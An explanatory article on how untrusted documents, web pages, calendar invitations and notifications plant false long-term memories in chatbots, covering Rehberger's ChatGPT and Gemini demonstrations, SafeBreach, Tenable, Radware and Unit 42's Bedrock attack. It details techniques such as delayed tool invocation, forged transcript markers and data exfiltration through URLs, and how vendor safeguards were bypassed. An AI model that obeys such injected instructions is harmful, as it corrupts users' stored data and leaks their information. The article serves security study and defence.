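# False long-term memories planted in chatbots by untrusted documents

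## How chatbots remember and how a document can give them orders

Chatbot assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot keep notes about the people who use them. If a user mentions that she does not eat meat, the assistant can save that fact and suggest vegetarian recipes when she asks for dinner ideas three weeks later. The same assistants also read text written by strangers, including web pages, emails, shared files and program code. If a stranger has hidden instructions in that text, the assistant may save a note that its user never gave it, and the note can keep shaping answers long after the user has closed the document. Here, a false memory is a stored fact, preference or instruction from an attacker that the assistant treats as coming from the user.

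Security researchers have several names for planting such a memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls it "sleeper memory poisoning", because the planted item can lie dormant until a suitable conversation. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "indirect memory poisoning". MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, files the technique under AML.T0080 (AI Agent Context Poisoning). The security foundation OWASP lists it as ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning) among its ten main risks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

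### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine which continuation it produces, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. The model retains nothing after a conversation ends, or even from one message to the next, so the surrounding software supplies the exchange so far again for every reply.

The context window is all the text a language model reads at once when it produces a reply. In a typical assistant, that text comes from several sources. The company that runs the product supplies system instructions, which set the tone, the rules and the functions the model may call. The user supplies questions. If the user attaches a report or asks about a web page, the software adds that text to the same sequence, along with the results of web searches and any other tools.

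The software marks where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the company's and the user's words priority over anything in a document. The training makes a model more likely to follow that order, but an attacker can look for wordings that defeat it. The markers are also text in the sequence, and the model processes all of the text with the same mechanism. Unlike a database, a context window has no separate channel for data. A programmer can send a database its commands through one channel and a customer's name through another, and the database will then never run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

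A flat rule against obeying documents would not solve the problem either, because users often want the assistant to follow a document's instructions. Someone who uploads a form and asks for help filling it in expects the assistant to follow the form's directions. The assistant has to judge from the wording and the situation which directions the user would endorse, and an attacker can write instructions that look like ones the user would endorse.

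Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness through instructions placed in outside content, which a model follows as if its user or developer had given them. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect attack in 2023, and researchers have since shown it working through web pages, emails and retrieved documents, with results including leaked data and unsafe tool use. The instructions can be hidden in parts of a web page's code that a browser never displays, or in white type on a white background. They can also sit in plain view on page 40 of a contract, because a user who asks for a summary usually doesn't intend to read the whole document.

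In an assistant without memory, the attack mostly ends with the conversation. Any file already leaked stays leaked, but the next conversation starts with a clean context window, so the attacker has to get the document in front of the model again. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a one-to-many effect in assistants that keep notes, where a single exposure can influence any number of later conversations.

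### Memory as text put back into the stream

Persistent memory is text about a user that an assistant stores and can reload in later conversations. The store is a file or a database outside the model. When a new conversation begins, or when the user asks something to which an old note seems relevant, the software copies some or all of the stored text into the context window. The model then reads "the user is vegetarian" along with the system instructions and the question, and produces a reply that fits. Its parameters have not changed, and the word "remember" stands for a copying operation. (Products differ in how they choose which notes to copy, which becomes important when a saved falsehood has to find its way back out.)

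So anyone who can get a line into the memory store can get it into future context windows. A well-trained model has some reason to distrust the line when it is part of someone else's document, but the line later appears among the assistant's own saved notes about its user.

### Who writes the notes

The memory writer is whatever decides what goes into the store. Three kinds are in use, and an attacker's text reaches each by a different path.

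A memory tool is a function that the chatbot's model calls during a conversation to save or delete a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example. When a user writes that she has moved to Lisbon, the model calls the function with a short sentence about Lisbon, and the software adds that sentence to the list of memories. The same model also reads the user's attachments, and its context window contains both the attachment and the function's description. An attacker therefore needs the injected text to trigger a function call, which is how a demonstration against Gemini worked.

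A session summariser is a separate model call that runs after a conversation ends and condenses it into text kept for future ones. Claude's older memory system, which Anthropic still documented for its Enterprise plans in August 2026, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it automatically summarises conversations and combines them into a synthesis, which it refreshes every 24 hours and supplies to each new standalone conversation. With a session summariser, the attacker's text does not have to trigger anything while the user is present, but it must remain in the transcript or the assistant's replies in a form that the summariser carries over. A demonstration against Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building assistants, used this method.

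A memory manager is a separate program that reads conversations and extracts items to store. The usual example in the research literature is Mem0, an open-source framework that developers add to their own assistants. The chatbot's model answers the user but writes no memories; the manager then goes over the exchange and selects what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that this makes defense harder because the manager runs asynchronously, on its own schedule. A check that operates during the conversation runs too early to detect what the manager will save, and by the time the manager runs, it has already taken in the hostile text.

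Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish only two regimes, the model's own tool and an external manager, and would count a session summariser as a manager. Treating summarisers separately is useful because they compress a whole session into continuous prose, whereas managers pick out separate items, so the two can keep or lose different information.

All three kinds of writer tend to rewrite what they store. Zang and colleagues note that a stored memory is often not a verbatim copy, since the writer may have shortened, filtered or reworded it. An attack on memory can therefore succeed even if none of the attacker's phrases survive, as long as the meaning does. It can also fail because a paraphrase dropped a detail the attack needed.

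### What four assistants keep in late 2026

ChatGPT has two memory designs, and users can switch between them in the settings where that option is available. The older one, labeled "legacy" in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, is an explicit list of individual items that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saved as useful context. The newer one, "improved memory", continually updates a broader summary. *Memory in ChatGPT* does not specify which program writes that summary, so outsiders cannot easily tell which of the three kinds of writer produces it.

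ChatGPT's memory also draws on a wider range of material than it once did. Depending on the plan and the region, this can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (lasting guidance that the user types into a settings page), files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Because an inbox consists largely of other people's writing, a stranger's text could, at least in principle, lead to a remark about the user more directly than if memory drew only on what the user typed.

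In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now adds topics to memory during a chat instead of summarising conversations after they end. Each topic is a short file that the user can open, edit or delete. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude has the new date in the next conversation. Ordinary chats also now share memory with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing over whole tasks, as long as Cowork runs in the cloud. A note from a chat can then be used in a task, such as making a budget spreadsheet, and vice versa. Each project has its own separate memory.

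By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some details, such as government ID numbers, even on request. Because these limits cover only certain subjects, they should keep out a false diagnosis but would not stop a false preference for a soft drink.

Google's Gemini uses both items that users save and information that it derives from their conversations. Users can save an item in the settings or by asking during a chat. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives as examples a request to always get vegetarian recipes and a reminder that the user does not own a car. An update described in Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* also lets Gemini retain key details and preferences from past chats. Google renamed this feature "memories" in March 2026, according to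 its *Release Notes*. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the generated content that Google collects.

In November 2026 Google began to show users a summary of what Gemini remembers about them. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the page sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users change or remove them. Google officially restricts the page to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the United States.

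The March update to Gemini also added an import function. The user pastes a prompt from Google into a rival assistant, the assistant writes out what it has stored, and the user pastes the result into Gemini. Claude has an experimental import function too. If a stored note is false, an import could carry it over to the new assistant.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, stores three kinds of memory: saved memories, details it infers from chat history, and custom instructions. Microsoft keeps them in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, the account that holds their work email. When the feature is on, Copilot extracts what Microsoft calls "key information" from chats and saves it without being asked. Microsoft first planned the general release of memory based on chat history for January, but later moved it to between mid-September and late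 October 2026, in a notice it has revised several times (Microsoft, 2025).

All four assistants can save or infer things without the user asking them to. This ability is most of the memory feature's appeal, and an attacker needs it too.

### Write, retrieve, use

Pulipaka and colleagues put the whole process into two short formulas. Let M be the store of memories before a conversation. The user's input U has two parts, U = (q, d), where q is the question and d is whatever document, page or email comes with it. W is the memory writer. After the conversation the store is

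M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

In words, the new store M' is the old store together with whatever the writer adds, and what the writer adds depends on the user's input and on what the store already holds. Some time later the user starts another conversation with a new input, U'. The retrieval mechanism R picks memories from the store that suit the new input, and the language model G generates an answer y from the new input and those memories:

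y = G(U', R(U', M'))

The old document d does not appear in the second formula. Anything it contributes to y has to pass through M'.

Pulipaka and colleagues mention a fairly harmless example, a marketing page that causes an assistant to remember that "the user prefers Brand X drinks". Suppose M holds two true notes, that the user lives in Leeds and that she has two children. She finds an article about garden parties (d) and asks for a summary (q). Someone with an interest in Brand X has added a hidden passage to the article. If the attack works, W(U, M) contains the sentence about Brand X, and M' has three notes where M had two. The user gets her summary and doesn't think about the article again.

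Two weeks later she asks for a shopping list for a birthday party. This request, U', does not contain the article. R selects the notes about the children and about drinks, and leaves out the one about Leeds as irrelevant. G then writes a list with balloons, a cake and six bottles of Brand X. If the article had been clean, the list would have included "soft drinks" instead, or perhaps a question about what the guests like.

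The attack could have failed at any of three points. The writer might have saved nothing, or only the true but useless observation that the user was reading about parties. The retrieval mechanism might have failed to retrieve the drinks note. Or the model might not have used the note even with it in the context window. Zang and colleagues list ways this happens, including when the model treats a memory as irrelevant or inconsistent, or gives other evidence more weight.

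Each point has its own measure. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the system saves the memory the attacker intended. The retrieval rate is the share of saved false memories that the system loads into a later conversation. The usage rate is the share of conversations with a loaded false memory in which that memory changes what the assistant says or does. An attack must succeed at all three points, so the rates multiply. With invented figures of 90, 80 and 50 per cent, 36 attempts in 100 would change what the assistant says or does, compared with the 90 that would save a false memory.

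Multiplying the three rates gives an exact result only if they all describe the same set of memories, and often they do not. Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval and use on the same 400 planted goals for every model, because models that resisted saving such memories would otherwise have left too few cases to measure. This is a sensible way to find the stage at which an attack fails, and they report combined rates separately to show the overall risk.

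The formulas simplify current products in two ways. First, ∪ only adds to memory, whereas ChatGPT's newer memory keeps revising a summary and Copilot may update or discard older details from chat history, so a real M' can lack things that M contained. Second, W takes the user's input but not the assistant's reply. This is accurate enough for a memory tool, but a memory manager or session summariser also sees the reply. If the user asked for a summary of a document, the reply restates the document in the assistant's own words, so a falsehood in it can reach the writer in both the attacker's wording and the assistant's.

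### What the attacker controls

The research is interesting largely because it assumes a weak attacker. In Pulipaka and colleagues' setup, the attacker controls only d, in the notation above. The attacker cannot see or alter the model's parameters, the system instructions, the memory writer, the retrieval mechanism or the store, cannot read the user's existing notes, and takes no part in the later conversation.

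An attacker can control d without owning the whole document. A product review, a comment in a code repository or one paragraph of a shared workspace file is enough if the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues model the hostile document as ordinary content with a two-part payload attached. The first part is the target memory, the sentence the attacker wants stored. The second is a wrapper meant to make the memory writer save that sentence as though it were a genuine note about the user. The researchers focus on wrappers that work as templates, so an attacker can insert a different target memory each time and attach the result to many kinds of documents without tailoring it to each.

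Zang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows roughly what subject the future question will concern, such as investments or software installation, but not its wording. They also assume that the attacker can build private copies of common memory systems to practise on, but gets no feedback from the real victim.

Other work on poisoned memory assumes the attacker has more access. AgentPoison, one of the attacks that Zang and colleagues discuss, requires the attacker to write entries directly into an agent's memory. MINJA and ER-MIA plant entries by conversing with the agent, and those entries can harm someone else only if the victim uses the same memory store, such as one shared by several users. A personal assistant that keeps a private memory for each account blocks both routes, but an untrusted document can still reach it because the user supplies the document herself.

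That dependence on the user is also the attacker's main limitation. Someone has to give the document to an assistant that has memory switched on, in a conversation that can write to that memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats create no memories, so a document read in one would not plant a false memory. If a ChatGPT user later saves a temporary chat, however, it becomes a regular chat, and ChatGPT may then use it for personalisation. An attacker who publishes a web page cannot choose which readers will meet these conditions and has to rely on enough of them doing so.

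### Facts and instructions

An attacker can plant a statement or an order in a chatbot's memory. "The user is 102", the false age planted in the demonstration against Gemini, is a statement. It affects an answer only when age is relevant, and only through what the model infers from it, which might lead it to suggest gentler exercise or give different advice about pensions. A stored instruction of the form "always do X" specifies the behaviour directly. It is closer to a prompt injection repeated in each conversation, since it can apply to every conversation if the software loads it into all of them.

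The memory store holds instructions and facts together. Google's examples of things to save include an instruction about vegetarian recipes and a fact about the user's car. This is reasonable product design, since people want to tell an assistant how to behave as well as who they are. But if a developer blocked everything phrased as a command, the assistant could no longer save the instructions users want it to remember.

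A memory's grammar is a poor guide to whether an assistant will treat it as a fact or an order. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a memory stating that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. It reads as a fact about the user's habits, but an assistant that can upload files may treat it as an order and send them to the attacker. The drink preference lies between the two, since it is a claim about the user that is of no value to anyone until the assistant acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues divided planted memories by what they were meant to influence, with 500 test cases aimed at conversation, beliefs and preferences and 200 aimed at tool use and other actions. This division reflects the possible damage better than grammar does, but the damage depends as much on the assistant as on the sentence, because a chatbot that can only talk can't act on the note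 about uploads.

Assistants that carry out tasks also keep notes about things other than their users. Zang and colleagues describe a documentation page that falsely presents an attacker's server as the official download site for a software package. An assistant that saves this as an installation note may recommend the server months later, when someone asks it to set up the package. Nothing in the note is attributed to the user, so the note falls outside the strict definition of a false memory, but it is stored and retrieved by the same steps.

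## False facts saved through the summary of a document

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used text from outside documents to trigger ChatGPT's memory tool. OpenAI introduced persistent memory in February 2024, and Rehberger found ways to tamper with it that May, according to Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection*. He described his tests in *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

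### ChatGPT in May 2024

Whenever ChatGPT called its memory tool, "Memory updated" appeared at the top of the reply, and the user could click it to see what had changed. Rehberger found that in later conversations, the software placed the saved memories at the end of the system instructions. A sentence from a stranger's document could therefore end up next to OpenAI's own instructions.

Rehberger tried three ways to plant false memories in ChatGPT. In one, he wrote a Google document containing a list of things to remember and referred to it in a chat, using ChatGPT's new ability to open files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. ChatGPT saved every bullet point as a separate memory and drew on the list in a new conversation. Uploading an image that contained instructions also worked. He could create dozens of false memories in a single attempt, and he could also make ChatGPT delete all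 of the user's real ones.

The third method used a web page, and it failed at first. ChatGPT fetched the page from Rehberger's server but did not call the memory tool. Injections through the browsing tool had been easy until then, so he concluded that OpenAI had added a protection without announcing it, and he tried to find out what it was.

The resistance may have come from a rule in the surrounding software. OpenAI could have disabled the memory tool in any conversation that had taken in outside content, which would work whatever the web page contained. The resistance may instead have come from a language model, either ChatGPT itself or a second model that checked the text for instructions. In that case, different wording might succeed.

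Other wordings succeeded. When the page asked for a picture and a new memory together, ChatGPT sometimes produced both, in at least two or three attempts. An instruction to save the memory only after a later message also worked a few times, but unreliably. In a follow-up post, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger reported that minor changes of wording had raised the success rate to "close to 100%". He gives no count of attempts, so the figure is rough, but even one success rules out a strict software rule. The protection was the model's tendency to ignore certain texts, so an attacker could search for ones it did not ignore. Rehberger found them without specialised methods such as automated testing of many variants. He found no protection for images and cloud documents.

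### An instruction that waits

The trick of waiting for a later message came from Rehberger's earlier work on Google Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. In November 2023 he was testing its extensions, tools that connect the chatbot to other services. He recounts in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* that injected text could make the chatbot search for flights, hotels and YouTube videos, but not call the Workspace extension, which reads the user's own emails and documents. Google had evidently foreseen the danger and blocked that extension when untrusted content came in.

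The block covered only one turn, meaning one message from the user and the reply to it. Rehberger wrote an email containing an instruction that applied to the user's next request. When he asked Gemini about the email, the Workspace extension stayed inactive. When he sent another message, Gemini used the extension to find a document in his Google Drive and bring its text into the chat, although he had not asked for it. Rehberger uses the term "delayed tool invocation" for this technique, in which an injected instruction makes the model call a tool only after the user's next reply.

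Rehberger reported the technique to Google that November. Google restricted the links and images that could have carried stolen text out of the chat. According to Techzine, it then took no further step against the delay itself, because nobody knew of another way to get the data out. That decision made some sense while a leak was the worst likely outcome, but Rehberger had already warned that the technique would become far more serious if Gemini gained a tool that could write or post content. A memory tool can write content, and an attacker can use it to plant a false fact without getting any data out.

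### The Gemini demonstration, turn by turn

Google gave Gemini a memory in 2024, at first only for Gemini Advanced subscribers. Rehberger reported a weakness to Google that December and published it in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini generally did not call the memory tool while processing untrusted content, so he again delayed the call.

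In the demonstration, the user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Almost all of the document is harmless, but a short passage at the top dictates a two-part ending for the summary. The first part is a request that Gemini save certain facts about the user if the user answers with one of a few common words. The second is a friendly offer, in which Gemini claims to know much more about Einstein and asks whether the user would like to hear it.

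Gemini writes an ordinary summary of the Einstein material and adds the conditional request and the offer, which appear as odd text near the end of the reply. It doesn't call the memory tool on this turn, so the block on sensitive tools isn't triggered, and no false memory has been saved yet.

On the second turn the user answers "yes", and Gemini calls the memory tool and saves the attacker's claims that the user has a particular nickname, is 102 years old, likes ice cream and cookies, and thinks the earth is flat. Rehberger's trigger words also included "no", so a user could also set off the attack by declining the offer to read more about Einstein. When Rehberger then asked Gemini about his age, Gemini answered from the planted memory.

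The protection failed because it depended on what had come in during the current turn. The second turn contained only a short word from the real user and no outside content. The attacker's request was still in the context window, but it was now part of Gemini's previous reply and marked as the assistant's own words. A model can't discount its own replies as heavily as it discounts orders in documents, because a user's "yes" has no meaning without the question before it. In Rehberger's account, Gemini treated the user's answer as an explicit instruction to save the facts.

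A request for a summary suits this attack well because the user wants the document to influence the assistant's reply. The attacker needs that influence to extend to one extra sentence, which then appears to be written by the assistant rather than the attacker.

The attack fails if the user closes the chat after reading the summary, or asks another question without using a trigger word. The conditional request appears on the screen between the summary and the offer, so a careful reader could notice it, although Rehberger expects this to become harder as replies grow longer. When Gemini saves the facts, it displays a clear notice with a link to the page of saved information.

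### What OpenAI and Google made of the reports

OpenAI closed Rehberger's 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected on Embrace The Red that an outsider could add to or erase a user's stored data, which he considers a security vulnerability unrelated to model safety.

Each side has a point. No program code malfunctioned in these tests. The memory tool saved what the model passed to it, and the model misjudged a piece of text, so in that sense the fault lay in the model. But the label suggests that the remedy is better training, and Rehberger's browsing tests had shown how easily an attacker could get around training. He wanted OpenAI to stop the software from calling such tools automatically once untrusted text had entered a chat. That works even when the model misjudges the text, and OpenAI later adopted a version of it for part of the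 product.

OpenAI has also changed which reports it accepts. Its newer Safety Bug Bounty pays outsiders for finding abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, including attacks in which a third party's text can reliably hijack a user's agent. Someone with a report like Rehberger's can now send it there, though the word "reliably" could exclude an attack that works only occasionally.

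Google rated the Gemini attack low in both likelihood and impact. In a statement to the news site Ars Technica, which Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* reproduces, Google said the attacker had to trick the user twice, first into summarising a hostile document and then into triggering the planted request. It considered the impact low because Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session, and it did not think the attack could scale.

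Rehberger replied that a rare attack can still significantly harm the person it reaches. False memories might lead an assistant to withhold information from its user, avoid certain topics or give misinformation. He acknowledged that the on-screen notice helps but added that many users might ignore it.

Google's estimate of likelihood is defensible for any one user but less convincing at scale, since an attacker can publish one document for many readers with no extra effort, and people summarise strangers' documents every day without being tricked into it. The argument about impact is now weaker still, because it rested on how little Gemini's memory did at the time, and Google has since extended that memory to details from past chats. However, nobody had shown the attack harming a real user, so the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, an AI-generated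 entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the demonstration as a hazard rather than an incident.

### Calendar invitations

An attacker who plants text in a document has to wait for the user to upload it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, removed that step by putting the injected text in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. Depending on the user's settings, an invitation from a stranger can appear in the calendar before the user accepts it. When the user asks Gemini about the week's events, Gemini reads the injected title along with the real appointments.

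Google had built Gemini from several agents, including one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices, under a central model called the orchestrator. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working text private, so a hostile calendar entry should not have been able to reach the smart-home controls. But the calendar agent passes its output to the orchestrator, and the researchers used the invitation title to put an instruction in that output. When the user next said "thanks", Gemini followed the instruction and opened the windows, switched on the boiler or started a video call, depending on the invitation. As with the Einstein document, the instruction got past a barrier by becoming part of the system's own output.

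In the study, Nassi and colleagues tested 14 attack scenarios on their own accounts and filmed the results. They did not demonstrate planting a memory, but they included it in their risk assessment as a known threat and credited Rehberger with demonstrating it.

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, works at the security company SafeBreach. SafeBreach later disclosed in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) that the earlier project had tried and failed to save information to Gemini's long-term memory. Delayed tool invocation had worked for every tool except memory and the scheduling of repeated actions. The company suspected that Google applied a stricter check to these features. Google may have tightened the memory tool after Rehberger's report in December 2024, or a calendar entry may have worked less well than an uploaded file, but SafeBreach's account doesn't settle which.

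This failure matters for the risk score that the calendar study gave to planted memories. Nassi and colleagues rated the likelihood of an attack by averaging six factors, each on a scale from 0 to 3 on which a higher number means an easier attack. For their attacks the factors were equipment (3), expertise (2), window of opportunity (3), prior knowledge (2), preparation time (3) and user interaction (2):

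(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". They judged the impact of disinformation through a planted memory to be minor, and in their matrix a "very likely" threat with a "minor" impact is a medium risk. By contrast, they rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical.

The researchers broadly agreed with Google about the harm from a false memory but disagreed about its likelihood, partly because they defined likelihood differently. Their scale measures how easily an attacker can mount an attack, whereas Google considered how probable it was that a user would complete every step. Their high likelihood score also came from attacks on other tools. Their own failed attempts to plant a memory through a calendar invitation suggest a lower score for that attack.

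### What Google has changed

The researchers sent their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that Nassi and colleagues published on the study's website, Google listed the measures it had introduced or strengthened: more requests for the user's approval before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers, which are programs that try to recognise and filter out malicious instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks against the live product. In June, Google (2025) described the same measures as layers of a wider defence that also includes training Gemini on hostile examples.

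SafeBreach tested the result that summer, this time with injected text in message notifications, which Gemini's voice assistant reads aloud on request. An attacker could use any app that sends notifications to the phone, including WhatsApp, Slack and text messaging. Voice also makes it more certain that the user will continue the conversation, because the assistant opens the microphone after asking a question and waits for an answer.

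SafeBreach reported that the older form of delayed tool invocation no longer worked. Gemini rejected every attempt in which the planted instruction was to open a window after the user said "yes" or "thanks". It did act when its last reply had explicitly asked whether to open the window and the user had answered "yes". SafeBreach inferred that Google's new check compares the assistant's last output with the user's answer and allows the action if the two fit together.

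Such a check would have stopped the Einstein document, in which the last question was about Einstein and the saved facts were about the user. But it can only examine the text of the conversation, which does not show whether the user noticed or understood what the chatbot asked. SafeBreach made Gemini ask for permission in a form that the user would overlook, alongside a harmless question that the user would hear and answer. Gemini then saved a false name for the user, "Danny", to long-term memory. This method worked where the calendar invitations had failed, perhaps because it supplied something that looked like the user's explicit consent.

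SafeBreach reported this to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published its account in June 2026, but the finding shows that an attacker could write to Gemini's memory in the summer of 2025, and SafeBreach does not claim that the method worked after the November update. A classifier can miss new wording, though, and Google has written that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

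### What OpenAI has changed

Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that a planted instruction could send a user's later conversations to an attacker. OpenAI first responded by closing the channel that carried the data out. In September 2024, Rehberger stated in a passage quoted by Futurism that a website or an untrusted document could still make ChatGPT store memories of the attacker's choosing.

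*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, examined how OpenAI separated web pages from ChatGPT's memory during browsing. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to open pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, so a hostile page could control its answer but could not directly access the memory store.

Tenable got past this barrier with much the same method Rehberger had used on Gemini. Its researchers put injected text in a comment under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarize the post. SearchGPT read the comment and ended its answer with instructions for ChatGPT. Those instructions were then part of the assistant's side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them and updated its memories. Tenable also found a display fault that could hide such instructions from the user while leaving them in the text the model reads. The user then couldn't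 catch the attack by reading the reply closely, although the "Memory updated" notice still appeared in Tenable's demonstration.

Tenable showed the memory attack on GPT-4o, an older model that some users could still choose. It confirmed several of its other attacks on GPT-5 but did not show this one on that model. The company had sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024. Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists six requests for an update between January and March 2025, with no answer recorded, and states that OpenAI has yet to deploy a solution.

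By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had also introduced the kind of rule that Rehberger had looked for and not found in 2024. According to *ZombieAgent*, a report by another security company, Radware, ChatGPT could no longer use memory in a chat after it had used Connectors, the feature that links it to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. This blocked the attack that Rehberger had carried out with a Google document. The rule did not cover files that the user shared with ChatGPT directly, and Radware found that instructions in such files could still create, change and delete memories.

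Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025 and lists a fix on 16 December, but does not explain what OpenAI changed. Radware, Rehberger and Tenable all tested individual saved memories, so their results do not show how an injected passage would affect ChatGPT's newer, summary-based memory.

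## False facts saved by the summary of a whole session

An attacker can also plant a false memory without making the chatbot call a memory tool. The session summariser that condenses a conversation afterwards also reads any web page the chatbot read during it. Jay Chen and Royce Lu of the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the company's threat research team.

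### A page about national parks

Chen and Lu built a travel assistant that could read websites and book, look up and cancel trips. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model. They switched memory on, gave each user a separate store and kept Amazon's default instructions for the conversation and the summary.

In the scenario, the attacker has no access to the chatbot. He publishes a page that lists five American national parks for a summer holiday, with the nearest airports, and hides text in the page's code. He then persuades the victim to give the chatbot the page's address. The chatbot fetches the page and replies with a guide to the parks and flight times from Washington, D.C. None of the hidden text appears in the reply.

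The victim doesn't have to do anything else for the false memory to be saved. Bedrock closes a session when the application ends it or when the user has been inactive for a set time, and then summarizes it. Leaving the chat therefore triggers the summary that saves the false memory, whereas in the Einstein demonstration against Gemini, a user who closed the chat after the first reply escaped the attack.

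### What the summariser receives

Bedrock builds the summariser's input from a template, which Unit 42 reprints. The template begins with guidelines on format, including a requirement that each summary contain at least two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The summaries of earlier sessions come next, followed by the transcript of the latest session, enclosed by opening and closing markers. More guidelines follow the closing marker.

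The transcript records the user's request, the chatbot's call to its page-reading tool, the result of that call and the chatbot's reply. The result field contains the fetched page, including its hidden text. Chen and Lu identify this as the only field in the summariser's input that the attacker controls.

One field was enough because the markers are also text, so the attacker could imitate them in the page. Bedrock copied the page into the transcript with the imitations intact. A false closing marker followed the harmless material about parks and made the conversation appear to be over. The attacker's instructions came next, in the same style of markup as the template. Then a false opening marker introduced an invented exchange between a user and an assistant, which repeated the instructions.

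According to Chen and Lu, the summariser treated the attacker's instructions as its own because they lay outside any conversation. The template probably helped, since its real additional guidelines also come after a closing marker. The invented exchange made the summariser more likely to include the instructions in the summary. The genuine closing marker further down then closed that exchange, so the whole text still looked well formed. Chen and Lu do not report testing these parts separately, so their demonstration does not show how much each contributed.

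### From the summary to the next session

The summariser wrote ordinary entries for the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but it also added the attacker's instructions under an invented topic, "validation goal". The template allows this because it lists the topics a summary must include but doesn't rule out others. Bedrock automatically saves every topic in a summary to memory, so it saved the attacker's instructions too.

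Several days later, the victim returned to book a flight to Kalispell, Montana. Bedrock had loaded the stored summary into the new session's system instructions, and the chatbot included the attacker's step in its plan. It booked the flight, then wrote the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with its page-reading tool. The victim saw a normal confirmation.

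The first conversation looked normal too, although the chatbot's model had read the same hidden text. Chen and Lu explain that the text was aimed at the summariser. It had nothing to do with the question about parks, so the model answering that question left it out. The imitation markers would also have had little effect on that model, because Bedrock's template for live conversations doesn't use them. Rehberger's attack on Gemini, by contrast, had to pass through the assistant's reply, where it left odd text that a careful reader could find. A user or filter that checked only the replies on Bedrock would have found nothing wrong.

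### Why a summariser is easy to exploit

A summariser has to read the whole session, including any text from strangers. Amazon could leave tool results out of the summariser's input, but booking references and prices also arrive as tool results, so the summary would omit details the user may need in a later session.

The default template makes the problem worse by requiring completeness. It includes instructions never to forget any detail of the conversation and to report all details of the assistant's actions. It has no instruction to treat web pages differently from the user's words or to ignore orders inside the transcript.

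Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that instructions for summarising typically do not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. The model then selects material by how important it seems, and an attacker can make a claim seem important by repeating it word for word or in paraphrase. Some systems start a summary when the context window is nearly full. Dash and colleagues point out that an attacker can then choose the length of a text so that it triggers the summary while the hostile passage is still in the window.

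The summary also loses the source of each statement. The transcript labels the page as a tool result, but Bedrock's summary has topics and no field for a source, so a goal that the user stated and a goal that a web page attributed to her can end up in the same form. When the next session's model reads "validation goal", it has no indication that the entry came from a page about national parks.

The user is also not there to object when the summary is written, because summarisation runs asynchronously after the session ends, according to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division. ChatGPT and Gemini displayed a notice when their memory tools saved something, but a user who has already left would not see one at the time. Bedrock lets developers view and clear the stored summaries, though AWS notes that a developer who is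 testing an agent can see a session's summary only after that session has ended. Whether the user ever sees it depends on what the developer builds. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store such text without any check between the model's decision and the write.

### Amazon's reply and the limits of the demonstration

Unit 42 discussed its findings with Amazon before publishing them. Amazon welcomed the research but considered the risk easy to reduce with Bedrock's existing features. It pointed to Guardrails, a filter that developers can attach to an agent, and said that the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Chen and Lu had used neither Guardrails nor Bedrock's default pre-processing check, in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe to process.

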